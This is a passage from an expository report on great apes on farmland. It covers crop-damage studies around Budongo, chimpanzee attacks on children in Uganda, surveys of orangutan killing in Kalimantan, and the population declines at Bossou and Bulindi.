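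Observers may also miss behaviours at sites where chimpanzees are shy of people. Researchers can adjust statistically for time spent at a site, but they see less behaviour in an hour of looking for frightened chimpanzees than in an hour of watching calm ones. Missed observations are unlikely to explain all of an effect as large as 88%, but the true loss could be considerably smaller.

Chimpanzees can keep some traditions despite heavy disturbance. Those at Bulindi still dig for honey with sticks and clasp hands overhead while grooming. They also swallow leaves more often than any other community in McLennan and Huffman's comparison.

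Nobody has shown that chimpanzees die sooner or have fewer young after losing a tradition. The best reason to expect some harm comes from bearded capuchins, South American monkeys that eat better because they crack nuts with stones. In 14 years of climate records at one site, rising temperatures were linked to fewer fruiting palms and to capuchins spending less time on the ground and using tools less. Young capuchins learn the skill slowly, by watching adults and handling the stones and shells they leave behind. If the adults stop cracking nuts, the young may not learn how, even if the palms recover.

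### New habits on farmland

Chimpanzees on farmland have also learned to eat crops, raid maize after dark and nest in eucalyptus. McCarthy and colleagues found that some feed on the bark of introduced trees. At Bulindi, chimpanzees swallow leaves to combat worms, sometimes including those of *Lantana camara*, an invasive shrub that researchers had not previously seen wild chimpanzees use this way.

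Such habits can become lasting traditions. Long-tailed macaques at a temple in Indonesia steal phones, glasses and bags from visitors and trade them back for food. They have done so for at least 30 years, while macaques at other temples have not. It is uncertain whether crop eating among apes is a tradition in the same sense.

The 2019 study mostly counted ways of using wild resources, so new farmland habits would do little to offset losses in its totals. But even a complete count would not show whether a community was better or worse off. Cracking nuts gives chimpanzees rich food with little danger from people. Taking maize at night may give them as much energy, but it exposes them to dogs, guards and perhaps pesticides.

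## What farmers lose, what they tolerate and when they kill

Around the Budongo Forest in Uganda, farmers lose far more to baboons, goats and wild pigs than to chimpanzees. For *Using Participatory Risk Mapping (PRM) to Identify and Understand People's Perceptions*, Webber and Hill (2014) checked 129 farms in four villages every week for three growing seasons in 2004 and 2005. They measured the damaged area and identified the animal responsible from tracks, dung, tooth marks and the pattern of damage. They also asked farmers which animals damaged their crops.

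| Animal | Damage events | Area damaged | Farms with damage | Farmers who named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboons | 164 | 2,060 m² | 37% | 54% |
| Goats | 250 | 1,665 m² | 59% | 7% |
| Wild pigs | 83 | 1,007 m² | 29% | 39% |
| Duikers (small antelopes) | 35 | 354 m² | 13% | 8% |
| Other monkeys | 92 | 212 m² | 26% | 17% |
| Chimpanzees | 13 | 9 m² | 2% | 3% |

Chimpanzees accounted for about 0.15% of the 6,094 square metres of crop damage measured. Their true share was higher, because the measurements left out fruit and sugar cane, which chimpanzees particularly like.

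For *Crop Damage by Primates*, Wallace and Hill (2012) watched 13 farms in the same area from hides for 1,803 hours in 2006 and counted every plant, stalk or fruit that an animal damaged. Chimpanzees made 12 of the 218 raids by primates and damaged an average of 14.8 items per raid, compared with 30.5 for baboons. That comes to about 4% of all the items primates damaged. Their share of the value may have been larger, since a jackfruit counted the same as a bean plant. The observers watched only in daylight, so they would have missed night raids like those at Sebitoli.

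Orangutans can be more of a nuisance where they live among fruit gardens. At Batang Serangan in Sumatra, Campbell-Smith, Campbell-Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Apes in Space*, recorded 1,204 raids in two years, counting all of one orangutan's visits to a farm in a day as a single raid. The animals damaged 7,699 fruits on 273 farms, or about six per raid and 14 per affected farm per year. That is a small loss for a farmer with many trees, but it could be serious for a family that relies on a few durian trees for cash.

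### The weight of a lost harvest

Average losses were also small at Budongo, where all the large animals together damaged about 47 square metres per farm over the three seasons, less than 1% of the average farm of 0.65 hectares. But a fifth of the farms had no such damage, so others lost more than the average. Nearly 70% of the farmers depended on farming as their main source of income. A household that loses a harvest may go short of food and have no money for school or medical care.

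Guarding crops also takes a lot of time. Maize is vulnerable for 8 to 12 weeks, but cassava planted beside the forest would need guarding for 18 months or more, which Webber and Hill found most households could not manage. Many farmers therefore planted maize at the forest edge and cassava nearer the house, although they knew animals would come for the maize. Land was scarce, and farmers thought the soil was better near the forest.

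People were on the farm during 75% of the primate raids that Wallace and Hill watched. Their presence alone made no measurable difference to how long the animals stayed, how far in they came or how many took part. The animals left whenever someone responded, but farmers responded to only about half of the raids. Farmers often failed to notice raids by one to three animals, and a typical chimpanzee raid at Budongo involved two or three. Fear of chimpanzees also made some farmers reluctant to drive them away.

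### Attacks on children

Farmers have good reason for this fear in some places. *A cry from the forest* (Butler, 2026), a magazine report from western Uganda, describes an attack near the town of Muhorro on 29 October 2025. According to the father, who heard the story from his family, about seven chimpanzees came up from the forest to a house in the village of Nyamiti, where the mother was working in the garden with her two daughters. One chimpanzee ran at the four-year-old. The mother grabbed the girl, and another chimpanzee took the five-month-old baby. The mother chased the animals into the forest and found the baby dead.

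Another farmer in Nyamiti told Butler that a chimpanzee had killed his 15-month-old son six years earlier. The boy's mother was afraid to return to the village, so the family moved to town, where living costs are higher. Butler reports that chimpanzees have killed or injured dozens of children in the villages around Muhorro, where an estimated 30 chimpanzees live in scattered patches of forest. Parents now keep their children indoors, and chimpanzees have attacked older children on the way to school.

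Butler writes that the chimpanzees have been hunting children. We know from villagers' accounts that chimpanzees seized small children, but not whether they meant to eat them. Hunger may be one cause, since farming has reduced the forest to patches too small to feed the chimpanzees. But hunger can't fully explain the attacks, because chimpanzees elsewhere have lost much of their forest without killing children so often.

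Attacks at Bossou in Guinea were rarer and less severe. Hockings and colleagues recorded 11 attacks on local people there between 1995 and 2009. All the victims survived, and most were children. Some of their families were angry and frightened afterwards, but others still drew on the traditional belief that chimpanzees deserve respect and protection.

Chimpanzees also attacked children at Bulindi in 2007, during fieldwork for McLennan's doctoral thesis, *Chimpanzee Ecology and Interactions with People in an Unprotected Human-Dominated Landscape* (2010). Adult males there were often aggressive towards people, apparently because people harassed them and competed with them for food and space. Driving chimpanzees away may therefore save a crop that day but make later encounters more dangerous, although the thesis does not establish how much of the aggression was a response to harassment.

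### What raises and lowers tolerance

Tolerance here means willingness to put up with apes and their damage without harming them. It depends only partly on how much the apes take. At Budongo, goats damaged crops on 59% of farms, but only 7% of farmers named them as a problem, while more than half named baboons.

Webber and Hill measured farmers' worries with an index. Each farmer listed the problems that might affect the crops. The first problem listed got a severity score of 1, the last got 2, and the others were spaced evenly between. If a farmer listed four problems and put wild animals second, for example, wild animals scored 1.33. The index is the share of farmers who mentioned a problem divided by its average severity score, so a higher number means greater worry. The index was 0.70 for wild animals, 0.13 for termites and 0.12 for bad weather, even though insects damaged crops on slightly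 more farms than large animals did.

This index depends on the order in which people answered, and farmers talking to wildlife researchers might well think of wildlife first. The interviewers tried to limit this bias by asking about problems in general before asking about animals. The order of answers alone also doesn't convincingly explain a gap this large.

A better explanation is that people mind damage more when they cannot control it or hold anybody responsible. A goat's owner can tether it or pay for what it eats, but nobody pays for what a baboon eats. Goats are also valuable to their owners, and their damage is less noticeable because they mostly eat leaves.

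Farmers also judged animals by how they behaved in the field. They complained that baboons destroyed even what they did not eat, but called chimpanzees "humble" and "respectful" because they seemed to take only what they needed. Farmers described chimpanzees as destroyers only when talking about sugar cane, a cash crop, so an animal can evidently lose much of its good reputation when it starts eating what the farmer plans to sell.

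The residents of Bulindi had grown less tolerant of chimpanzees within a few years. Most said they feared the animals, and many told McLennan that the chimpanzees had changed for the worse, raiding crops more and coming into the villages. These complaints coincided with commercial logging and more intensive farming. The interviews, held between 2006 and 2008, relied on memory for earlier years, so residents may have remembered the chimpanzees as better behaved than they were. But the chimpanzees had lost forest, so the residents were probably right that something had changed.

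Land rights also affect tolerance, because they affect whether people keep the forest where apes feed. McLennan found that poverty, insecure land rights, weak law enforcement and corruption left people at Bulindi with little reason to keep the forest on their land. Someone who might lose a plot next year has more to gain by selling its timber now. The chimpanzees then turn to the neighbours' crops, so other households may bear the damage from one household's timber sale.

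### Custom, religion and law

Traditional protection has helped chimpanzees at Bossou, but it appears to have done less for orangutans in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. For *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia*, Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues (2011) asked villagers whether their community's customary law protected orangutans. Among people who had seen orangutans near their village, 15% of those who said yes had killed an orangutan themselves, compared with 10% of those who said no.

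The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors, such as religion and time spent in the forest, so it does not mean that customary protection encourages killing. Communities may also be more likely to have rules about orangutans where people meet them often.

Eight per cent of respondents who knew that Indonesian law protects orangutans said they had killed one, compared with 19% of those who believed that it does not. The law may have deterred some people, but those who knew that killing was a crime also had more reason to hide having done it.

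Religion seems to matter mainly for whether people kill orangutans for food. *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013), a later analysis of the same interviews, found that Muslims, and people in mostly Muslim villages, were less likely to do so. Killings in these villages were more often a response to conflict, so an orangutan in a garden may still be killed even where fewer people hunt for meat.

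Legal protection can cause resentment. Campbell-Smith and colleagues note that Sumatran farmers are not allowed to shoot or remove an orangutan as they might another pest, and warn that this frustration can lead people to kill orangutans in secret. This is a general argument, and they did not measure how often it happens. In Nyamiti, the village chairman told Butler that the government refused to take the chimpanzees away and thought they were "worth more than our children". When Butler asked a crowd there whether anyone liked the chimpanzees, nobody raised a hand.

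People were much friendlier to chimpanzees on the edge of Kibale National Park, where many local people earn money from tourism. A member of a conservation group told Butler that hardly anyone minded when chimpanzees raided crops. He is not a typical farmer, and despite the good relations he described, snares have injured many chimpanzees at Sebitoli, in the same park.

### From damage to steel traps

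Some Ugandan farmers defend their crops with steel leg-hold traps, whose jaws snap shut when an animal steps between them. Between 2007 and 2011, such traps caught at least five chimpanzees at Bulindi, in a community of little more than 20. A chimpanzee that gets free may still lose a hand or foot.

Even a farmer who respects chimpanzees may maim one with a trap set for another animal. The farmers at Budongo disliked baboons and wild pigs far more than chimpanzees, but a trap set for a baboon will close just as readily on a chimpanzee. We therefore cannot tell from the number of trapped chimpanzees how many farmers were taking revenge on them.

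Retaliatory killing, in the strict sense, means killing an ape because of crop damage, an attack or fear of an attack. Researchers can seldom observe it because it is usually illegal and happens out of sight, so the largest attempt to find out how often and why people kill apes relied on asking people.

### The Kalimantan survey

Between April 2008 and September 2009, 18 conservation organisations working with Meijaard and colleagues interviewed 6,983 people in 687 villages across three provinces of Kalimantan. The researchers had identified 1,717 villages in or near the orangutan's range and randomly sampled 40% of them, drawing from areas at high, medium and low risk of land-use change. They left out national parks, where some information on hunting already existed.

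Interviewers spoke to about ten people in each village, 89% of them men. They asked whether people had seen orangutans, whether the animals raided crops, how many orangutans they had ever killed, and how many orangutans people had killed around the village in the past year. They also asked each person to identify animals from photographs, and the researchers kept answers about orangutans only from those who recognised an orangutan and at least one of two other local primates, a red leaf monkey and a gibbon. About 17% of respondents could not reliably identify an orangutan.

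Of the 4,732 reliable respondents who answered the question, 232 (4.9%) said they had killed at least one orangutan. Most had killed one or two, but one man reported killing 70 and another 100. The researchers excluded these two men from their estimate of the yearly total for the region.

| What people reported | Main assumption | Orangutans killed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans they had killed themselves, averaged over the years since they were 13 | People recalled and reported their own killings accurately | 2,540 | 1,970–3,100 |
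| Killings near the village in the past year, added together | Every report was about a different orangutan | 1,750 | 1,700–1,790 |
| Killings near the village in the past year, averaged within each village | Everyone in a village was describing the same killings | 785 | 750–815 |

Suppose three people in one village each reported that somebody had killed an orangutan that year. The second method counts three orangutans and the third counts one. The true number could be anywhere from one to three, and the interviewers couldn't check. The narrow intervals for these two methods are misleading because they include the sampling error from choosing villages but not the much larger uncertainty about whether several reports described the same killing.

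The lifetime figure also relies on people's memories of events that may be decades old, and it averages over years when there were more orangutans to kill. It is therefore a poor guide to the level of killing by 2008, and the lower figures for the past year do not prove that killing had declined.

Extrapolation may also have inflated the lifetime figure. The researchers applied the respondents' answers to all males aged 15 or over in the region, but according to Davis and colleagues, interviewers had looked for people who knew about orangutans. Such people probably spend more time in the forest than their neighbours, and time in the forest was one of the strongest predictors of having killed an orangutan.

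Dishonesty could have shifted the estimates either way, since some people may have hidden a crime and others may have boasted of their skill as hunters. People in the same village agreed more often when they said that nobody had killed an orangutan than when they reported a killing. News of a killing may not have reached everyone, and some of the reports may have been false. Meijaard and colleagues did not do a second survey to check.

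The survey is good evidence that people were killing orangutans across much of Kalimantan, because at least one reliable respondent in 179 of the 687 villages reported a killing at some time. Its yearly totals are much less certain, but even the lowest could be enough to make a slow-breeding population decline.

### How much of the killing was retaliation?

People who reported conflict with orangutans over crops were more likely to have killed one. Among reliable respondents who had seen orangutans near their village, 53 of the 231 who reported such conflict had killed an orangutan (23%), compared with 107 of the 1,440 who reported none (7%).

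However, about two-thirds of the people in this group who had killed an orangutan reported no conflict. Those who reported conflict every week or month were also no more likely to have killed one (21%) than those who reported it once a year or less (24%). If retaliation explained most of the difference, more frequent raids should have led to more killing. Some people may meet orangutans more often, which would give them more chances both to see raids and to kill.

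Conflict over crops was most common in the lowlands, where fields and plantations have replaced much of the forest, while killing was more common in the forested uplands and among people who went into the forest to log, hunt or mine.

Davis and colleagues looked more closely at the answers of 143 people who had killed a total of 328 orangutans and had given a clear reason. They left out the man who reported killing 100.

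| Reason given | People | Orangutans killed |
|---|---|---|
| To eat | 80 | 146 |
| Fear or self-defence | 22 | 29 |
| Crop damage | 12 | 25 |
| By accident, while hunting other animals | 7 | 14 |
| Traditional medicine | 5 | 24 |
| To capture the young | 5 | 6 |
| Sport | 4 | 9 |
| Other trade in animals or meat | 3 | 66 |
| The orangutan interrupted forestry work | 3 | 3 |
| Someone paid or forced them | 2 | 6 |

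Davis and colleagues counted fear, crop damage, forestry work and payment as conflict. Together these account for 27% of the people and 19% of the orangutans, while crop damage alone accounts for about 8% of each.

If the same 8% applied to the estimates for the past year, people were killing roughly 60 to 140 orangutans a year over crops. This is only a rough guide, because the reasons came from a small number of killers and covered their whole lives, not just the past year. Food and crop damage can also overlap as reasons, since a farmer might shoot an orangutan in a durian tree to protect the fruit and then eat the meat, but most people gave only one reason.

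The share of orangutan killings that were for food is uncertain. In the original analysis, only 14% of those who had killed an orangutan gave food as their reason, while 41% gave no known reason. Davis and colleagues arrived at 56%, partly by excluding unclear answers. They also seem to have classified some answers differently, since they counted 80 people who killed for food, while 14% of the original 232 is only about 32. When people explained why others in their village had killed orangutans, 54% said for food and 10% said because of crop damage. These answers agree well with the later analysis, and people have less reason to hide a neighbour's motive than their own.

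The estimates of total killings for each reason are less reliable. The 2013 paper's abstract gives a range of 12,690 to 29,024 conflict killings over the respondents' hunting lifetimes, but its results section gives 16,275 to 35,203. With either range, conflict would account for a larger share of killings than it did in the unweighted interview answers, because the researchers weighted those answers by the number of men in each province.

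### Later estimates

Interviewers returned to 79 of the villages about ten years later and spoke to 431 people. *Killing of orangutans in Kalimantan* (Massingham, Meijaard and colleagues) found that in 24 villages (30%), at least one person reported that somebody had killed an orangutan there in the past ten years. In nine villages (11%), someone reported a killing in the past year, about half the share the researchers calculated for the earlier survey.

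Killing may have declined, but the comparison is weak because the later study covered far fewer villages and avoided asking people directly whether they had killed an orangutan. People may also have become less willing to talk about killing. The researchers concluded that their data showed no clear decline, and they did not estimate how many orangutans people were killing. They also gave a lower range, 630 to 1,357, for the number killed in the year before the earlier survey, citing a 2012 publication as well as the original paper.

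The interviewers asked people what an imaginary forest worker called Kevin would do, rather than asking about their own behaviour. In one scenario, Kevin was armed and saw an orangutan near his village, where orangutans had already damaged his crops. Only 3.5% of people said he would kill it, though this was the highest share for any scenario. When Kevin had killed an infant's mother, 40% said he would keep or sell the infant.

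Few people expected Kevin to kill an orangutan for meat, which conflicts with the earlier finding that food was the main motive. Attitudes or diets may have changed, or people may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. What most people would do is a poor measure of the danger. If one person in 30 would shoot an orangutan, an animal that passes many farms might still meet that person.

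Sherman, Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Orangutan killing and trade in Indonesia*, collected reports of crimes against orangutans from news stories, rescue centres and official records. They found 2,229 reported crimes between 2007 and 2019, including killing, injury, capture and trade. Only 22 court cases followed, and 20 ended in convictions. Of the 1,712 crimes involving Bornean orangutans, about half were killings, or roughly 70 a year. They inferred many of these killings from captive infants, because people nearly always have to kill the mother to take her young.

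The researchers then estimated how many killings had gone unreported. They had no detection rate for crimes against orangutans, so they borrowed rates for other crimes, including poaching in the United States (1.2%) and illegal logging in Indonesia (3.2%). Each reported killing represents about 83 actual killings at a detection rate of 1.2%, and ten at a rate of 10%. Using the rates below 10%, the average estimate of the share of Bornean orangutans killed was 6.3% according to the paper's results, or 5.1% according to its abstract. These figures depend mostly on the assumed rates, so they don't independently support the totals from the interviews.

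### A conflict between people?

Some researchers argue that human-wildlife conflict is often a dispute between groups of people. Webber and Hill cite studies in which complaints about animals near protected areas expressed anger at conservation laws and at losing access to land. On this view, a farmer who complains about a chimpanzee may be objecting to the officials who protect it, in which case reducing crop damage would not end the complaint. Farmers' different reactions to goats and baboons fit this argument, because they worried most about animals whose damage nobody would pay for.

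Unusually, most people around the Mabi-Yaya Nature Reserve in south-eastern Côte d'Ivoire appeared to support conservation. The government created the reserve in 2019 by joining two existing state forests, and the development organisation Nitidae reported that 94% of people in nearby villages were in favour. Pruvost and Leblan (2024), in *Political ecology survey of human-chimpanzee coexistence within postwar Mabi-Yaya Nature Reserve*, point out that this figure excluded two villages that mostly opposed the reserve. Including them lowers it to 81%, which is still surprisingly high, since the forests' new status took away people's right to gather forest products there.

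To find out why, the researchers spent 20 days in Mébifon, a village surrounded by protected forest. Its residents include the Attié, who regard themselves as the original owners of the land, and farmers from other regions and neighbouring countries. Disputes over who may own and farm land helped cause the country's armed conflicts between 2002 and 2011. Some Attié residents complained that newcomers were planting cocoa inside the reserve without paying them the customary tribute. These residents supported the reserve because it kept newcomers off land the Attié considered their own.

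Their support did little for the chimpanzees. A survey in the late 1980s estimated that about 180 chimpanzees lived in the Mabi part of the reserve. In 2022, Pruvost and Leblan searched about 30 square kilometres of it for 20 days and found 29 nests, only one of them fresh. They also found 134 traps and snares and 29 used cartridges, and heard six gunshots. Tall forest still covered more than 80% of the reserve in 2020, so they concluded that hunting had done more than habitat loss to bring the chimpanzees close to extinction there.

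Mabi-Yaya is strong evidence that people's support for a reserve can have little to do with tolerance of the animals in it. It is weaker evidence about why chimpanzees died, because the researchers stayed in only one of the 15 communities around the reserve and studied people's views of the land, not their reasons for hunting. People can hunt for meat without having a grievance against anyone. Political conflict may have made hunting easier, as chimpanzees in Taï National Park also declined steeply during the same years of instability.

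The argument also fails to explain most of the killing in Kalimantan. Most people who gave a clear reason said they had wanted food. If disputes between people were behind the killing, many would have cited anger over crops, land or conservation. Davis and colleagues caution that logging and poverty may lie behind a decision to hunt, but this is a much broader claim than that the hunter was in conflict with another group.

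The villagers of Nyamiti are in conflict with chimpanzees that kill children and with a government that, according to the chairman, has told them to leave instead of moving the animals. A fairer government might ease their resentment, but parents would still be afraid to let their children walk to school. When Butler asked whether income from tourism might change their minds, the chairman said that no amount of money would bring the children back.

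## Whether the populations last

Traps, traffic, disease and lost forest all change an ape population through the same few quantities:

next year's number = this year's number + births − natural deaths − deaths caused by people + arrivals − departures

Researchers often have a rough count of the apes living among farms, but know much less about their births, deaths and movements. A steady count therefore does not show that a population will last.

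### A community of 20 chimpanzees

An invented example illustrates how narrow the margin is. Suppose a community of 20 chimpanzees includes six breeding females who each give birth every 5.5 years, which makes about 1.1 births a year. If half the young reach adulthood, the community gains about 0.55 adults a year. If one adult dies of natural causes every two years and arrivals balance departures, the community grows by only about one adult every 20 years.

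| Situation | New adults per year | Adult deaths per year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six breeding females, arrivals equal departures | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| The same, with one extra adult death every two years | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Five breeding females instead of six | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Six breeding females, but all young females leave and none arrive | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.23 |

One extra death every two years, whether in a trap or on a road, turns slight growth into steady decline. Losing a single breeding female is enough to wipe out the surplus, because the community also loses the young she would have had. (Natural deaths would fall slightly in a smaller group, so the balance with five females would be closer to zero than the table shows.)

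The last row matters most for isolated communities, because most young female chimpanzees leave home to breed. If half of the adults that die are female, this community loses a breeding female about every four years. Without newcomers, it would have no breeding females left after about 24 years, even if people killed no chimpanzees. Some daughters might stay, which would slow the decline but raise the risk of inbreeding.

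Luck also strongly affects a group this small. Five births take four or five years, and there is about a 3% chance that all five infants will be male.

### Bossou, from 20 to three

The community at Bossou, in Guinea, was about the size of this invented one. According to Kyoto University, it had between 16 and 23 chimpanzees at the end of every year from 1976 to 2002. A flu-like epidemic struck in 2003, and the community never recovered. Later counts come from the Green Corridor Project's *The Chimpanzees of Bossou*, the news report *Oldest chimp from renown Guinean group dies* (2022), and Howard-Spink, Matsuzawa and colleagues' *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use* (2025).

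| Year | Chimpanzees at Bossou | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 21 | Kyoto University |
| 1990 | 20 | Kyoto University |
| 2002 | 19 | Kyoto University |
| 2003 | 15 | Kyoto University |
| 2005 | 12 | Kyoto University |
| 2009 | 13 | Kyoto University |
| 2016 | 8 | Howard-Spink and colleagues |
| 2017 | 7 | Green Corridor Project |
| 2022 | 6 or 7 | *Oldest chimp from renown Guinean group dies* |
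| 2025 | 3 | Howard-Spink and colleagues |

Accounts differ on how many chimpanzees died in the epidemic. Matsuzawa, Humle and colleagues (2004), in *Wild Chimpanzees at Bossou-Nimba*, report that the chimpanzees began to cough in late November 2003 and that five died within a month. The 2022 news report gives seven deaths. In the Kyoto figures, the year-end count fell by only four, but the death rate was 26%, or five of the 19 animals. Five is therefore the best-supported number, and a birth probably offset one death.

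The epidemic alone does not explain the collapse. It killed two very old females, an adolescent male and two infants, but no female in her prime. A 12-year-old female who lost her first infant in the epidemic stayed for two months and then disappeared, probably to join another community. The population fell again during 2005, from 16 to 12.

The longer-standing problem was that no new females had joined the community in the four decades to 2017, according to the Green Corridor Project. Breeding seems to have gone well. Mothers at Bossou gave birth about as often as chimpanzees elsewhere, and Kyoto University gives an infant survival rate of 79%. But too many of the young left. In 2016, four of the eight remaining chimpanzees were females estimated to be 56 to 61 years old, close to the maximum for the species in the wild.

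The nearby Nimba Mountains, 4 kilometres from Bossou, have many more chimpanzees. Mongabay's *Guinea's crab-fishing chimps are in good health, study shows, but threats loom* (2023) reports that researchers who analysed DNA from dung identified at least 136 adults in four communities on the western slopes. If the young mother did reach another community, chimpanzees can cross the gap. But a female who leaves Bossou has to cross it to find a new community, while one born in the mountains can join a neighbouring community without leaving them. This may explain why chimpanzees left Bossou but none came in.

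Bossou also shows that tolerance is not enough to sustain a population. Villagers believed the chimpanzees were reincarnated ancestors, protected them, and preserved a 320-hectare block of forest around the village. They celebrated when a female gave birth in 2020. Their protection probably helped the chimpanzee community last as long as it did, but it could not supply young females. Howard-Spink and colleagues describe the decline since the epidemic as irrecoverable.

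### Losses that arrive late

Ecologists use the term extinction debt for future losses that past damage has already made likely. Long-lived animals can build up a large debt because adults survive in places where they can no longer replace themselves. At Bossou, for example, numbers held for about 25 years after females had stopped arriving, then fell as the old females died. The epidemic was a new cause of loss, so not all of the later decline was already likely in 2002. But without newcomers the community would probably have shrunk anyway, only more slowly.

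Such a debt could go unnoticed for even longer in orangutans. Suppose all the adults in a forest fragment stopped raising young, and 98% of them survived each year. After 15 years, about 74% would still be alive and building nests. A nest survey could easily miss a decline of that size, even though the population would die out unless other orangutans moved in.

A group with an extinction debt may still recover if young females can reach it while it has breeding males and enough forest. The chance of recovery shrinks as the group ages, so the best time to act is while the population still looks stable.

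### Bulindi, stable at about 20

Bulindi, in Uganda, lost chimpanzees faster than Bossou did, but its decline stopped. Researchers estimated that the community had 30 or more members in 2006–2008. By 2012, when they could identify every animal, it was down to about 20, and it has had between 18 and 22 since. The latest full count, in 2024, was 22.

The IUCN profile attributes the fall at least partly to trapping. Even if all five chimpanzees known to have been trapped between 2007 and 2011 had died, their deaths would explain only about half of the fall. Other animals may have died unseen or moved away. The first figure may also have been too high, because it was an estimate rather than a count of known individuals.

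The profile credits conservation work for the stable numbers since then, but the count alone can't show this, because the number had already stayed within the same range for three years when the local conservation project started in 2015. The project may well have prevented a second decline, as people were still clearing forest and a car killed an adult female and her infant on the main road. The numbers may also have held steady partly because fewer chimpanzees stepped into traps after 2011.

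Bulindi now resembles Bossou before the epidemic, with about 20 chimpanzees and few newcomers. Two females arrived between 2012 and 2024, or one every six years. At that rate, newcomers alone could maintain the community's five or six adult females only if each newcomer bred for 30 years or more, so some daughters will probably have to stay and breed. Bulindi's population has been stable for 12 years, which is encouraging, but Bossou's was stable for 26 years before the epidemic.

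### More chimpanzees than expected between two forests

Bulindi's large advantage over Bossou is that other chimpanzee communities live among the farms around it. It lies in a stretch of about 1,200 square kilometres between the Budongo and Bugoma forests, which each have more than 600 chimpanzees. McCarthy, Lester and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic censusing identifies an unexpectedly sizeable population of an endangered large mammal*, counted the chimpanzees between the forests by collecting their dung.

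The team gathered 865 samples across 633 square kilometres between 2011 and 2013 and obtained usable DNA from 662 of them. These came from 182 chimpanzees, each found in an average of 3.5 samples. The researchers then used how often the same animals reappeared to estimate how many they had missed. If many animals are found only once, there are probably more to find.

Two models gave different estimates of the number of chimpanzees. The first assumed that every chimpanzee in the area could have been sampled, and gave 256, with a 95% interval of 246 to 321. The second used the location of each sample to allow for animals that spent most of their time outside the searched areas, and gave 319, with an interval of 288 to 357. The second figure may be slightly high, because the model included small pieces of continuous forest and assumed that chimpanzees also lived in distant fragments nobody had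 searched.

The researchers checked the first method against three communities of known size. It gave 19 for Bulindi, the correct number, and 38 for Kasongoire, which had 34. It gave 8 for Kasokwa, which had 15, probably because the team had searched little there. Both totals could also be too low if the team missed many infants, whose dung is hard to find.

The study's genetic count of 256 chimpanzees corrects an earlier estimate of about 70 and is not a sign of growth, though accounts of the study often stress that the count was more than three times the estimate. The earlier figure came from a national survey that counted nests in a few fragments near Bugoma and extrapolated from them. McLennan later suggested up to 260 by applying the density at Bulindi to similar habitat across the region, and the genetic count agrees well with his figure. Even if no chimpanzee had died, a population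 with the birth rate in the invented example would have needed about 24 years to grow from 70 to 256.

The samples came from at least nine communities. Most Y-chromosome lineages occurred in only one community, as expected if males still stay where they were born. This part of chimpanzee society seems to have survived the clearing of the forest. But the communities were small, with an estimated five to 48 animals each, so they depend on females being able to move between them.

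Chimpanzees also lived densely in the remaining forest, at 2.1 per square kilometre, compared with about 1.3 in Budongo and 2 in Bugoma. Food may be plentiful, since the riverside forest has many fruit trees and the chimpanzees also eat crops outside it. Alternatively, animals from cleared land may have crowded in. A single count cannot separate these explanations or show whether numbers were rising or falling. McCarthy and colleagues thought the population was unlikely to last if the clearing continued.

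### Sinks among the farms

Some of these communities could be sinks, meaning they would shrink without newcomers. Suppose that every five years a community loses one more adult than it raises, and one young female joins it from elsewhere. Its count would be the same at each five-yearly census. If farmers then cleared the forest these females travel through, the community would begin to shrink even though nothing inside it had changed.

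A sink can also harm the population that supplies it. If a young female leaves a safe forest for a village with plenty of fruit and many traps, and dies before she breeds, the forest population loses her too. Removing every sink would still be a mistake, because a community that loses animals overall may give travelling females somewhere to stop and send some of its own young elsewhere.

Researchers know every chimpanzee at Bulindi, and they recorded two arrivals in 12 years. That is probably too few to have replaced all the adults that died, so most of the replacements that kept the population steady must have been born there. Nobody has comparable records for most of the other communities between Budongo and Bugoma, or for most of the forest fragments where orangutans live.

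### The western chimpanzee's decline

The western chimpanzee, the subspecies that lives at Bossou, has had the largest measured decline. Researchers compared nest counts from two years at each of 20 sites, which together held about 25,000 of the estimated 35,000 western chimpanzees left. They concluded that numbers had fallen by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, a figure repeated in IUCN's *New report highlights challenges and opportunities for offsetting private sector damage* (2021).

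A fall of 80% in 24 years averages 6% to 7% a year. In the invented community of 20, that would be a net loss of about 1.3 chimpanzees a year. With no births at all, the community would lose only about one a year from natural deaths. Poor breeding therefore cannot explain a decline this fast, and hunting, disease or other causes must have killed many more animals than usual.

The estimate covers parks and large forests as well as farmland, so it does not show how well chimpanzees cope with farming. The exact size of the decline is also uncertain because, with only two surveys per site, a change in how people searched for nests could look like a change in the number of chimpanzees. But 20 sites hold most of the subspecies, and a stable population would appear to be in steep decline only if many of those sites had large errors in the same direction.

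Newer figures from Moyen-Bafing National Park, an important site in Guinea, show how hard it is to follow a trend over a few years. Using camera traps, the Wild Chimpanzee Foundation estimated between 0.46 and 1.12 chimpanzees per square kilometre in 2019–2021, and between 0.2 and 0.61 in 2022–2023. The middle of the range fell by about half, but the two ranges overlap. For the population to halve that quickly, very many chimpanzees would have to die or move away, so some of the difference probably comes from the sampling.

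### Orangutans in Sabah

In Sabah, crews have counted orangutan nests from helicopters in two rounds of surveys. *Aerial Surveys Give New Estimates for Orangutans in Sabah, Malaysia* reports about 11,000 orangutans from the first round, in 2002–2003, with a 95% interval of 8,000 to 18,000. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* (Simon, Davies and Ancrenaz, 2019) estimates 9,558 from the second, in 2014–2017, with an interval of 6,815 to 15,129.

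The totals differ by 13%, which is far less than the uncertainty in either. The second survey covered more ground and found small groups that the first had missed, so comparing the totals could hide a decline. The results for separate areas are more useful. Large populations in the interior, where companies log some of the forest but do not clear it, stayed stable over the 15 years, while populations in the east, where oil palm surrounds the remaining forest, declined.

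This contrast suggests that orangutans tolerate logging much better than conversion to plantations. It fits the lower density that Seaman and colleagues found in estate remnants. Fifteen years is only about two birth intervals for an orangutan, so even the stable populations need longer monitoring.

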